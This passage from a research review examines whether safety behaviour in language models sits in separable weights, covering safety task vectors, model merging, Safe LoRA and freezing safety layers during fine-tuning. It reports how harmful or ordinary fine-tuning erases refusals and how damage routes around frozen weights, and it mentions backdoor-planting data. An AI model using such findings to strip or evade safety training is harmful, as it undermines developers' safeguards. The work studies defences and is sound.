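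Activation directions can in principle be translated from one model to another. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tried this with four small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, all fine-tuned on insecure code. Syed counted how many answers to 115 ordinary questions contained stray code. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the count by 21 to 51 answers, while subtracting random directions had almost no effect in three of the four models.

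Syed then fitted a linear map from each model's activations to each of the others' and used it to translate the directions. Six of the 12 translated directions reduced stray code, by 13 to 46 answers, but random directions did about as well, so the experiment gives no good evidence for a misalignment direction shared across models. Stray code is also a poor measure of harmful intent. Each direction is the average difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, so it could reflect a habit of writing code.

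Syed's control with secure code should have settled that last point. The direction it produced had an effect size of 0.0 and separated the two sets of activations no better than chance. Almost any fine-tuning shifts a model's activations a little, so a result this close to zero may mean that the control model barely trained, or that the test ran without the fine-tuned weights.

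## Adding and merging safety task vectors

Researchers can add two weight updates together to test whether one model can keep the effects of both, which comparing the updates for similarity does not show. If training for safety and training for mathematics changed separate weights, and neither change disturbed the other's effect, the merged model would keep both abilities. If they changed the same weights in opposite directions, the merged model should lose some of one ability or both.

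### Task arithmetic

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of adding and subtracting fine-tunes. A task vector is τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_start, where θ is the model's weights. Adding λτ to a model with the same architecture should give it some of what the fine-tune learned, with λ setting the strength. Subtracting τ should weaken the ability or habit that fine-tuning produced, and adding several task vectors merges several fine-tunes into one model without further training.

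"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" mainly studies image classifiers. Adding the vectors for two tasks produced a merged model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tunes. With all eight tasks, it kept 91.2%. The paper also fine-tunes GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracts the resulting vector from the original model. This reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while a random vector of the same size made no difference.

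A made-up model with three weights shows how adding task vectors can fail. It refuses harmful requests if the first and third weights add up to at least 4.

| Weight | Start | Safety vector | Mathematics vector | Sum of the vectors | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

With the safety vector alone, the two weights are 3 and 2, so the model refuses. In the merged model they are 3 and 0, and it answers. The third weight drops to 0 because the vectors have opposite signs there, while the first two weights keep their full changes from training.

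TIES, a popular merging method, tries to resolve such conflicts. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) explains that TIES discards small changes and then resolves conflicts in sign. It keeps the changes whose sign has the larger total magnitude, so in this example it would keep the −2 and drop the 1. The third weight would end at −1, and the model would be even further from refusing.

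Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors were usually close to perpendicular, with higher cosine similarities for related tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition. They speculated that this is why the vectors interfere so little. A single linear layer W illustrates the reasoning. After the safety and maths vectors are added, the layer's output for a harmful request with input x is (W + τ_safety + τ_maths)x, so the interference is τ_maths x. Training builds each update from the layer's inputs. If harmful requests and mathematics problems give the layer perpendicular inputs, the two task vectors are perpendicular and the interference is zero.

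Near-perpendicular task vectors can still change exactly the same weights. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of zero, although they change the same two weights, one of them in opposite directions. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models are highly nonlinear, so adding two vectors does not necessarily add their effects.

### One safety vector for five fine-tunes

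If the same safety vector could repair many different fine-tunes, those fine-tunes might all have damaged something in common. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) tested such a repair, called RESTA. To get a vector for safety alone, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtracted its weights from the original's.

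They then added half of the vector to models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B-Chat on five ordinary datasets. They used one safety vector for all the fully fine-tuned models and another for all the LoRA models. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to CatQA, their own set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories. The original model gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of the questions.

| Fine-tuned on | Full fine-tuning | With safety vector | LoRA | With safety vector |
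|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese instructions | 28.9% | 7.1% | 36.0% | 15.0% |
| Hindi instructions | 8.0% | 1.3% | 21.2% | 6.2% |
| English instructions | 34.0% | 9.4% | 33.2% | 13.5% |
| Code | 27.0% | 3.9% | 46.4% | 20.9% |
| Mathematics | 12.9% | 1.8% | 31.1% | 10.5% |

The vector removed more than half of the unsafe answers in each of the ten models, and accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. This test was somewhat easy because its questions and the 100 used to build the vector both came from CatQA. But on HarmfulQA, a separate benchmark, the fully fine-tuned models' average rate of unsafe answers fell from 10.6% to 1.5%, the same as the original model's rate.

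Transfer between languages was weaker. Bhardwaj and colleagues translated CatQA into Vietnamese and Chinese and tested the models fine-tuned on English and Chinese instructions. Although the vector was made from English questions, in the LoRA versions it reversed about 60% of the increase in unsafe answers for Vietnamese and 44% for Chinese, compared with 63% for English. The repaired models still gave unsafe answers to 27% of the Vietnamese questions and 38% of the Chinese ones, partly because the original model was already less safe in those languages.

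Results on other models are mixed. Kim and colleagues compared RESTA with WSR-Tune on their mathematics-trained models. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, RESTA halved average attack success but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. In the 13B version, attack success did not fall. In Gemma-2-9B, it fell by only 0.8 points, while accuracy dropped by 11.9. In Qwen-2.5-7B, RESTA halved attack success with almost no loss of accuracy. Ordinary training had left several of these models fairly safe, so RESTA had less damage to repair than in the original experiments.

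### Repair and damage can lie in different weights

RESTA's derivation assumes that a fine-tuning update consists of a useful part minus some multiple of the safety vector. Under this assumption, adding that multiple back would cancel the damage exactly, but the repair can also work when the assumption is false.

Suppose the three-weight model goes through safety training and then mathematics training, which again leaves its weights at 3, 3 and 0. The model stopped refusing because mathematics training lowered the third weight. Adding half of the safety vector, as in RESTA, raises the first weight by 1 and the third by 0.5. This brings their sum to 4.5, so the model refuses again. Two thirds of that increase comes from the first weight, which mathematics training had not changed.

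RESTA's success therefore shows that one direction can restore refusal after several kinds of fine-tuning, but not that those fine-tunes damaged the same weights or that the damage lay along that direction. The result is also consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' evidence against a separate safety subspace, since a direction can strengthen refusal and affect other abilities too. Measuring the cosine between the safety vector and each of the five task vectors would test RESTA's assumption more directly. If the assumption is right, the cosines should be clearly negative.

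A strong enough push towards refusing could also hide almost any kind of damage. Testing the model on harmless requests that sound alarming would help detect this. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment* reports that existing merging methods did not resolve the difficulty of refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

### Alignment vectors in medicine, finance and mathematics

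Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, tried to align versions of Llama-3-8B that had been trained on medicine or finance but had never gone through safety training. They subtracted the base model's weights from each specialist model's weights to get a domain vector, and from those of the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct to get an alignment vector. Their method, MergeAlign, adds one domain vector and the alignment vector to the base model.

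In both domains, the merged model was as safe as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and kept nearly all of the specialist model's performance. Further preference training with LoRA worked less well. It made the medical model about 15% safer but the financial model no safer, and it lowered performance in the specialist domain.

This is good evidence that one alignment vector can work with two domains, but weak evidence about a safety region, because the vector, like any alignment update, includes more than safety. The safety questions were also general, drawn from BeaverTails and a collection of attempts to provoke harmful replies. Dangerous medical advice or misleading financial advice could involve different weights, and Thakkar and colleagues say they still plan to test safety within each domain. They did not include a legal model.

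Thakkar and colleagues also tried the method on specialist models from the Qwen-2.5 family. Adding the alignment vector made the coding model safer with little loss of coding ability, but it reduced both safety and mathematical skill in the mathematics model. They suggest that reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights, but that alone would not explain why RESTA's vector left mathematical accuracy intact. RESTA's mathematics model was trained on only a few thousand school problems, whereas Qwen-2.5-Math is a full specialist model whose weights have probably moved much further from the base. The effect of adding a safety vector may therefore depend more on how much fine-tuning changed the weights than on the subject the model was trained on.

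The strength of the alignment vector also affects some safety measures more than others. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes models at points between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Moving towards the base model lowered safety scores on ToxiGen, which was used here to measure toxic output. But scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% in Qwen. This suggests that the alignment vector improves safety largely by changing what the model is willing to write, and that the base model already has the knowledge needed for harmful answers.

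### Correcting only some layers

RESTA and MergeAlign add the safety vector to the whole model. Safe LoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) instead corrects only the layers where fine-tuning seems to have moved away from safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) describes how it works. The difference between an aligned model and its unaligned version defines a safety subspace. Safe LoRA projects each LoRA update onto this subspace and replaces the update with its projection if the similarity between the two is below a threshold.

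For example, suppose a layer's update is (3, 4) and the safety subspace is the line along (1, 0). The projection is (3, 0), and its cosine with the original update is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the method would replace (3, 4) with (3, 0). This also shortens the update from 5 to 3, so the model may become safer because some of its training has been undone. Shortening the original updates in the same layers by the same amount, without changing their direction, would help separate the effect of shortening from the effect of changing direction.

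SafeMERGE (2025) chooses layers by a similar test, but merges those that fail with the corresponding layers of a safety-tuned model. Both methods rely on the alignment update, so they could miss a layer where fine-tuning removed refusal through a new mechanism.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Safe LoRA with ordinary LoRA on four models and four tasks. For two of the tasks, the training answers were just a letter or a word. Some of the fine-tuned models then responded to harmful requests with a single letter, and the safety judge often rated this as unsafe. The results for school mathematics and science questions, where models wrote out their reasoning, are easier to interpret. The table gives the most accurate version under each method:

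| Model and task | LoRA, accuracy | Safe LoRA, accuracy | LoRA, harmful answers | Safe LoRA, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 35.8% | 32.7% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B, mathematics | 72.8% | 79.1% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B, mathematics | 76.8% | 81.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 55.4% | 47.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
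| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B, science | 75.3% | 76.8% | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

Safe LoRA reduced harmful answers in six of the eight comparisons, but it made both 8B models less safe and less accurate after science training. If the projection reliably separated safety from other abilities, it should not have reduced both safety and accuracy. Some of the differences may come from training settings, which also varied because Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose the most accurate version separately for each method.

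### When merged updates interfere

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) showed that merging an unsafe model with safe ones can make the result unsafe. A merged model can also be less safe than any of its sources. In *LED-Merging* (2025), Ma, Liu and colleagues merged Mistral-7B-Instruct with a version of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics. The two models had attack success rates of 54.8% and 46.0% on HarmBench. Merging them with TIES produced a model with a rate of 62.0%.

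LED-Merging is an attempt to prevent such losses by keeping the important weights for each task apart. The method works in three steps:

1. It computes SNIP scores for each task in both the base model and the fine-tuned one, using that task's data.
2. It keeps the weights that score highly in both models.
3. It drops any weight selected for more than one task, then adds what remains of the task vectors to the base model.

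In the three-weight example, the third step would drop the third weight from both vectors if both tasks had selected it. The merged weights would then be 3, 3 and 1. The first and third would add up to 4, just enough for the model to refuse, but the model would lose the mathematics task's change to the third weight.

Removing the third step shows how much the shared weights matter in the real Mistral models:

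| Model | Attack success, HarmBench | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 54.8% | 50.2% | 9.7% |
| Mathematics-trained | 46.0% | 75.4% | 27.3% |
| Merged, shared weights kept | 63.0% | 72.9% | 23.2% |
| Merged, shared weights dropped | 16.0% | 50.3% | 14.2% |

Dropping the shared weights made the model much safer but removed almost all of its advantage in school mathematics. The merged model kept about 90% of the difference between its two sources with the shared weights, but less than 1% without them. On harder problems, it kept 76% with them and 25% without. Ma and colleagues describe the result as a balance between safety and usefulness, but it is also strong evidence that much of the mathematical gain depended on weights that the same method selected for safety.

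It is less clear why the merged model was so much safer than either source. The merge left out many of the changes that had taught both models to follow instructions, so the merged model may have been less able to carry out harmful requests. Ma and colleagues found that some other merges looked safe only because they no longer answered anything properly. Dropping the same number of equally high-scoring weights at random would show whether the gain in safety depended on the weights being shared.

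Merging can also damage an ability that both source models have. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a mathematics-trained version of Llama-3-8B scored 81.1% and 79.0% on school mathematics, but none of the merges with a reported score reached 60%. Two models may learn the same skill through different changes that do not work together. A loss of refusals after merging therefore does not by itself show that safety and the other task require opposite changes to the same weights.

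### Two safety skills in one model

The updates for two safety skills can interfere as well. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B once to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and once to refuse jailbreak attempts. The two task vectors had a cosine of only 0.011. If perpendicular vectors could always be added safely, the merged model should have kept both skills:

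| Model | Correct harm ratings | Jailbreak attempts refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Average of the two | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |

Merging preserved refusal but not rating. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difference in the vectors' size. The refusal model had trained on about 29 times as many examples as the rating model, and its vector was four to five times as long in every layer. TIES resolved 73.5% of the sign conflicts in favor of the refusal vector.

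With the refusal model retrained on the same number of examples as the rating model, the average of the two still rated only 10.5% of prompts correctly. Another method, which drops changes at random before applying TIES, now kept more of the rating skill, at 20.0%, but the merged model refused only 29.2% of jailbreak attempts. Vector size therefore affected which skill survived, but making the training sets equal did not preserve both skills.

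These merges also halved each vector, and Choudhary and colleagues did not test the rating vector alone at half strength. If half the vector is too weak to produce ratings, the merged model would lose the skill even without interference. The scores may also understate what the merged models recognise. Guessing among four levels would be right about 25% of the time, so a score of 0.6% means the model rarely gave a usable rating. It may have recognised the harm and refused to answer. A classifier trained on its activations could test whether it recognised the harm.

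*Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (2024) computes a mask for each task after merging, marking the weights that the task needs. Counting how many masks include each weight separates the weights that several tasks share from those that only one task needs. This method would suit safety well, with one mask for each kind of harm and others for ordinary tasks.

Choudhary and colleagues ran a similar search on attention heads, looking for the smallest set that could preserve each skill when the output of every other head was replaced with its average. Rating harm required 76 of the model's 104 heads and refusing required 63, with 46 in both sets. Two random sets of those sizes would also share 46 heads on average, so the overlap is no evidence of a common safety mechanism. In the experiment with equal training sets, each skill required 62 heads and the two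 shared 36, compared with 37 expected by chance. The search found only one workable set per model, and other sets might have done as well.

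## Fine-tuning with the safety subset frozen

Freezing the safety region is meant to prevent damage to a model's safety during training, whereas merging repairs or combines models afterward. How well freezing works depends on how much safety can degrade when only the other weights change.

### Erosion by harmless data

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two datasets of everyday instructions with answers. Both models gave more harmful answers afterwards (described in Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*).

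Newer models have the same weakness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained Qwen3-8B on Alpaca and used a reward model to score its answers to harmful questions, with higher scores for safer answers. The score fell from about 5 to 3.8 after training on 3,000 examples and to −0.3 after training on 50,000.

The damage varies greatly with the choice of harmless examples. When Wang and colleagues trained models on different sets of 1,000 Dolly examples, attack success on CatQA ranged from 1% to 84% in Qwen3-8B, from 5% to 80% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0% to 45% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They chose the sets to differ in expected risk, so random sets would probably vary less.

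Training on unfamiliar text seems to cause most of the damage to safety. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on those answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than one trained on the original answers. This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that training a model on text it would already produce leaves most of its weights unchanged.

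Training on harmless data doesn't always make a model less safe, though. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Qwen-3-4B gave harmful answers to 27.0% of harmful prompts before training on school mathematics. Afterward, its most accurate version did so for 8.5%. In most of their models, harmfulness rose during the first one or two passes over the data and then fell again, so the measured damage also depends on when training stops.

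### Freezing individual weights

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing could prevent this erosion in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores and trained the others on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples. The table gives attack success in ordinary use:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
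| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The frozen shares correspond to 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the weights in the model's layers, which hold about 96% of all its weights. Even the smallest share should include all the weights whose removal ended refusals, because those weights came from the top few per cent of safety scores. Freezing them still did nothing to preserve the model's refusals.

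Freezing helped against fine-tuning on 10 examples, but substantial protection required freezing a large part of the model. Freezing any two thirds of the weights should slow training, and Wei and colleagues did not try freezing randomly chosen weights. They also did not report how well the frozen models learned from the Alpaca examples. The fall from 94% to 89% is too small to interpret, because the sampling error of that difference is about four points on a test of 100 requests.

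### A route around the frozen weights

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could create alternative pathways that bypass a model's safety region. They take the idea from Andrew Lee and colleagues, who studied how preference training made GPT-2 less toxic. The trained model could still produce toxic text, but it had learned to bypass the regions that triggered it.

A frozen weight always multiplies its input by the same number, but fine-tuning can change that input by changing unfrozen weights in earlier layers. Suppose a harmful request activates four weights of 0.5 each in a network's first layer, which sum to a hidden value of 2. The second layer multiplies this value by a weight of 1 and adds a constant of −1, giving a refusal score of 1. The network refuses when the score is above zero, so it refuses this request.

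By a SNIP-type score, the second-layer weight is four times as important as any of the others, so a developer freezes it first:

| What else is frozen | Change to the free weights | Hidden value | Refusal score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 2 | 1 | Refuses |
| Nothing | One first-layer weight set to zero | 1.5 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| Nothing | All four first-layer weights lowered by 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | Answers |
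| Two first-layer weights | The other two lowered by 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | Refuses |
| Two first-layer weights | The other two lowered by 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | Answers |
| All first-layer weights | Constant lowered to −2.5 | 2 | −0.5 | Answers |

No single first-layer weight is essential, so a deletion test would miss all four. Small changes to all four can together end refusal while the most important weight stays fixed. If two are frozen, the other two have to change more, which could explain why freezing many weights helped against 10 examples but hardly at all against 50. In the last row, the evidence of harm reaches the second layer intact, but a later change overrides it.

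LoRA freezes all the original weights, not just the safety subset, but the matrices it adds can still stop the model from refusing. A provider that offers LoRA fine-tuning therefore has to restrict those matrices too.

Poppi and colleagues found that changes to 20% of the weights had about the same effect as a whole harmful fine-tune. Those changes are enough to cause the harm, but if a provider froze those weights, fine-tuning might still cause it by changing others.

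### Freezing whole layers

Lee and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the damage can move. They fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers until the models almost never refused. They then ran each damaged model and its original on the same text, replacing the damaged model's vector at one layer with the original's at every token.

As the replacement moved to deeper layers, refusal returned fairly abruptly at a certain depth, around layer 15 in one set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the original vector from this depth, the model could refuse even though its later layers were still damaged. That made the layers up to this depth a natural target for protection.

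The researchers therefore froze all the layers up to each model's measured depth, with some margin in Llama's case, and repeated the harmful training on the layers above. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model. They tested refusal by looking for stock phrases in coherent answers, and had Llama-Guard-3-8B judge whether the answers were unsafe. The ranges cover three random seeds:

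| Model | Early layers frozen | Refusals with early layers frozen | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, early layers frozen | Unsafe answers, late layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
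| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Before the harmful training, all six models refused more than 90% of the requests. Training the last eight layers of Yi-1.5-9B was enough to nearly eliminate its refusals. Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B gave the same result for refusals.

The freeze partly worked, since unsafe answers fell much more in some models. With the early layers frozen, 30% of answers across the six models contained no stock refusal but were safe according to Llama-Guard, compared with 7% without freezing. Almost all of these answers were fluent, and two thirds included an explicit legal or ethical warning. Freezing the late layers had little effect in most models, so the benefit came from freezing the early layers.

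With layers 0 to 17 of the Llama model frozen, the depth at which refusal returned moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. It had to move past layer 17, because the original and damaged models were identical through that layer and swapping identical vectors changes nothing. But refusal could have returned at layer 18, and the further delay of nine or ten layers suggests that the damage had spread well beyond the frozen boundary. This corresponds to the last row of the invented example, since freezing the early layers prevents any change to the information that reaches the boundary.

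The SafeLayer paper had earlier reported a better result from freezing a band of middle layers. According to Lee and colleagues, this largely preserved refusals that full fine-tuning destroyed when the training data were ordinary instructions or examples that plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behavior). Lee and colleagues froze the published bands in four models and trained the rest of each model on 100 harmful examples. The models then refused 0% to 19% of harmful requests, and the researchers could not distinguish the effect of freezing the published band from that of freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in any of the models.

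This result does not refute the original one, even though Li and colleagues could not reproduce how SafeLayer chose its bands. Training on harmful examples directly reinforces any change that makes a harmful answer more likely, whichever weights are left unfrozen. Training on ordinary instructions weakens refusals only as a side effect, so freezing some of the weights may be enough to reduce the damage.

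Freezing also protects less as the amount of harmful data increases. In the Llama model, freezing the early layers kept refusals near their original level after training on ten harmful examples but not after 25. Lee and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into training for an ordinary task. With 5% harmful data, the frozen model refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and still learned the task. With 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing could therefore protect a customer whose data contain a few harmful examples by accident, but a malicious customer could include more.

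### Locating a behavior and changing it

Researchers who edit facts in language models have met a similar problem. They often locate a fact by causal tracing, which disturbs the model's input and then restores the original activations in one layer at a time to see which layer brings back the right answer. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that edits work best at a different layer from the one this method identifies.

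This can happen in the invented network. If training has lowered the first-layer weights, restoring the hidden value to 2 brings refusal back, so tracing would locate refusal at that value. But this shows only that the value is sufficient for refusal while the later weights stay as they are. Training can also remove refusal by lowering the constant while the hidden value stays at 2.

Localization is even less useful for defence than for editing, because a defender has to block every place where a harmful change could work, while an editor needs only one that works. A restoration test identifies a place where refusal can be recovered, but not the other places where training could remove it.

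### More successful attempts

Other methods have kept models safer during fine-tuning on harmless data. Li and Kim (2024) argue in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* that safety alignment mainly teaches a model to choose between complying and refusing, along with a few standard ways to refuse. If so, a small number of units might be enough for safety alignment. They define units as neurons or channels in the attention and MLP blocks, and score each by how much its activity varies across harmful prompts and across ordinary ones.

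In Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 1.3% of the units mattered mainly for safety, and 71% mattered for both safety and general ability. Li and Kim trained the model on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, and separately on Dolly. In one version, they froze the safety units and the top 6% of shared units, about 7.5% of the total. In the other, they froze all the safety and shared units. They measured attack success on AdvBench by refusal phrases, and had GPT-4 rate answers to HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests. The HEx-PHI figures give the share of answers with the worst rating:

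| Model and training data | Test | Ordinary training | About 7.5% frozen | All safety and shared units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | AdvBench | 5.3% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | HEx-PHI | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | AdvBench | 11.9% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | HEx-PHI | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | AdvBench | 14.2% | 11.2% | 11.0% |
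| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | AdvBench | 61.2% | 51.4% | 40.6% |

Freezing helped in every case, but it helped Llama-3-8B-Instruct much less. Li and Kim also trained the frozen models for twice as many passes, so that they fitted the training data at least as well as the unfrozen ones. This makes it unlikely that the frozen models were safer only because they had learned less.

The 7.5% figure needs qualification. Li and Kim mention that they first ran one pass with all the safety and shared units frozen, then froze only the smaller set. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they also froze the first 12 layers to save computation. They did not test freezing an equal number of random units. They compared their method with LoRA and two other lightweight kinds of fine-tuning, all of which damaged safety more than full fine-tuning did. These comparisons show that leaving the original weights unchanged is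 not enough to preserve safety, but they don't show that the choice of frozen units mattered.

A unit's role can change even when its weights are frozen, because its score depends on its activity, which can shift when its inputs from earlier layers change. Without freezing, more than 65% of the safety units in Llama-2-7B-Chat took on other roles during training on Dolly. Li and Kim report that fewer safety units became general-purpose when their weights were frozen, which suggests that changes in their inputs did not usually undo the protection from freezing.

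*RSN-Tune*, from *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, works differently. Before a customer's training begins, the method strengthens refusals by training only those safety neurons that do not also handle ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, apparently without freezing anything. The table gives attack success, with mathematics accuracy in brackets:

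| Model | Before mathematics training | After mathematics training | After, with all safety neurons trained first | After, with RSN-Tune first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% (16.8%) | 41% (26.5%) | 38% (27.2%) | 26% (26.2%) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 36% (43.7%) | 79% (63.4%) | 72% (61.8%) | 41% (63.2%) |

Strengthening all the safety neurons did little to preserve safety during later training. In Mistral, this reduced the success rate of direct harmful requests to zero, but mathematics training then raised it to 72%. RSN-Tune, which strengthens only the safety neurons that don't also serve general purposes, worked much better and barely reduced accuracy. Zhao and colleagues think that mathematics training overwrites safety in the neurons that serve both purposes. They suggest that RSN-Tune did not prevent all the damage because too few safety neurons were free of this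 overlap. Strengthening refusals in the same number of random neurons would show whether the choice of neurons explains the benefit.

Freezing individual weights also limited the damage from ordinary training, both when Kim and colleagues froze 10% and when Qi and colleagues froze 90%.

### Why the results are hard to compare

The experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the outcome:

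| Study and model | Training data | Examples | Unit frozen | Share frozen | Safety test | Without → with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 10 | Single weight | 67% of weights | AdvBench, refusal phrases | Attack success 53% → 23% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 100 | Single weight | 67% of weights | AdvBench, refusal phrases | Attack success 94% → 89% |
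| Li and Kim, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 52,000 | Neuron or channel | About 7.5% of units | AdvBench, refusal phrases | Attack success 5.3% → 3.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | School mathematics | About 7,500 | None (safety neurons trained first) | None | Harmful requests, keywords | Attack success 41% → 26% |
| Lee and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers | 100 | Layer | 18 of 32 layers | AdvBench, refusal phrases and coherence | Refusals 0% → 0–1% |
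| Lee and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers | 100 | Layer (SafeLayer's band) | 9 of 32 layers | AdvBench, refusal phrases and coherence | Refusals 1–13% → 0–10% |

After training on Alpaca with nothing frozen, the same model had an attack success rate of 94% in Wei and colleagues' study but only 5.3% in Li and Kim's, although Li and Kim used over 500 times as many examples. Li and Kim attribute their success partly to choosing whole neurons instead of single weights, but their training did far less damage even without freezing. To show that the choice of unit made the difference, they would need to repeat Wei and colleagues' training with their own units frozen.

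Training settings could account for much of this gap. Wang and colleagues used a ten times higher learning rate, meaning larger training steps, when they wanted to damage safety more. The data may also have differed. Fraser and colleagues used a version of Alpaca without its safety-related questions, whereas Li and Kim do not mention removing them. Even a few refusals in the data could help preserve safety.

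Chance also affects safety scores. Fraser and colleagues repeated identical training with five random seeds and measured the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled, which ranged from 73% to 82% in the most extreme case. Repeated tests of the same model also gave different results when it sampled its answers at random. A fall from 5.3% to 3.0% in a single pair of models is therefore weak evidence. The improvements on other tests make it more convincing, but those tests used the same trained models, so chance differences in training could affect all the results.

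Different safety tests can support opposite conclusions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that mathematics training made Llama-3.1-8B safer on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, but less safe on harmful prompts from BeaverTails. Further training Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca often made it comply with more harmful requests while Llama-Guard classified fewer of its answers as harmful. Checking for refusal phrases and using Llama-Guard also gave different results on about 11% of the 91,090 answers that Lee and colleagues tested, nearly always because a safe answer contained no stock refusal.

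A loss of ability can distort the results in either direction. Llama-Guard and tests for refusal phrases can both count nonsense as unsafe, which makes a damaged model look dangerous. But a judge that checks for useful harmful content can rate a model as safe because it has become too weak to carry out a harmful request. And if freezing prevents a model from learning its new task, the model may keep its refusals only because training hardly changed it.

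These problems affect some of the freezing results more than others. Lee and colleagues used three seeds, checked that answers were coherent and froze an equal number of layers elsewhere for comparison. Refusals stayed at or below 3% in all six models with their early layers frozen, so neither chance nor incoherent answers can explain the loss of explicit refusals. It is less certain how dangerous the answers were, because the share that Llama-Guard judged unsafe in OLMo-2-13B ranged from 23% to 63% depending on the seed.

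## How curvature can carry harmless training into safety-sensitive directions

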